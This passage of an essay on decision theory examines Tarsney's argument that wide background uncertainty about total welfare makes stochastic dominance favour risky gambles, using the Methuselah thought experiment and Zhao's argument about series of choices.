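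Someone who is certain that the background has a lower limit can't use the result for this gamble, because losing 1 could take the total below that limit. Tarsney thinks we should give zero probability only to what is impossible or directly contradicted by observation, but accepts that this is controversial.

Independence may be the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the gamble loses whenever the background is below its median and wins whenever it is above. Every total below the median then falls by 1, so no amount of noise produces dominance. If the gamble instead wins below the median and loses above it, the very highest totals fall, and dominance fails again. Real choices can have such links. For example, whether insects have experiences affects both how much value the world already contains and how much good a project to help insects would do.

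### Whether it should bear on a local choice

Even if the tails are heavy enough, it seems strange that a decision about a dangerous rescue depends on uncertainty about beings in distant galaxies. Tarsney tries to make this less strange with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. He can have 100 happy years for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 happy years and otherwise none. Either choice seems reasonable. The story then adds a box that will give him a random number of further years, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 10,000. The years are happy if the number is positive and unhappy if it is negative, and a happy year and an unhappy year cancel out.

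Methuselah now has a 50.0% chance of at least 100 happy years if he chooses the sure option, and a 50.2% chance if he takes the gamble. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching every other threshold, so Tarsney concludes that he should take it. A utilitarian who is equally uncertain about the rest of the universe faces the same distributions of total welfare, and by the same reasoning should gamble.

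The analogy depends on caring about the total. Methuselah will live through whatever the box adds, but a rescuer may care only about how many people they themselves save. For that rescuer the background is not part of the result, so the crossing remains. Tarsney argues that people with narrower concerns still have wide background uncertainty, since even one's own lifetime welfare is very uncertain compared with what most choices put at stake. But this uncertainty can remove the crossing only if they judge a choice by the total that includes it, rather than by the difference the choice makes.

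Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* also considers more than the single choice, in this case the series of decisions it belongs to. Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer that we choose the option with the highest expected value throughout the series. This supports maximizing expected value on a given occasion only to the extent that the whole series should guide each choice in it.

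Suppose Methuselah could open the box before choosing. Whatever number he found, he would add the same known amount to both options, so their distributions would cross and he could permissibly take the sure 100 years. Yet if he chooses without opening it, Tarsney's theory requires him to gamble. This is puzzling because he can know in advance that any number he might find would remove that requirement.

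Tarsney's theory has this consequence because it judges each choice separately. If Methuselah plans to take the sure option whatever the box contains, his plan gives the same distribution of total years as choosing the sure option with the box closed, so the plan to gamble whatever the box contains dominates it. By the utility theorem, anyone with an increasing utility function and finite expected utilities who prefers the sure option at some numbers must prefer the gamble at others. Someone with the utility function −e^(−kx) and a large enough k would prefer the sure option at every number, but with the box closed their expected utility is minus infinity whichever option they choose.
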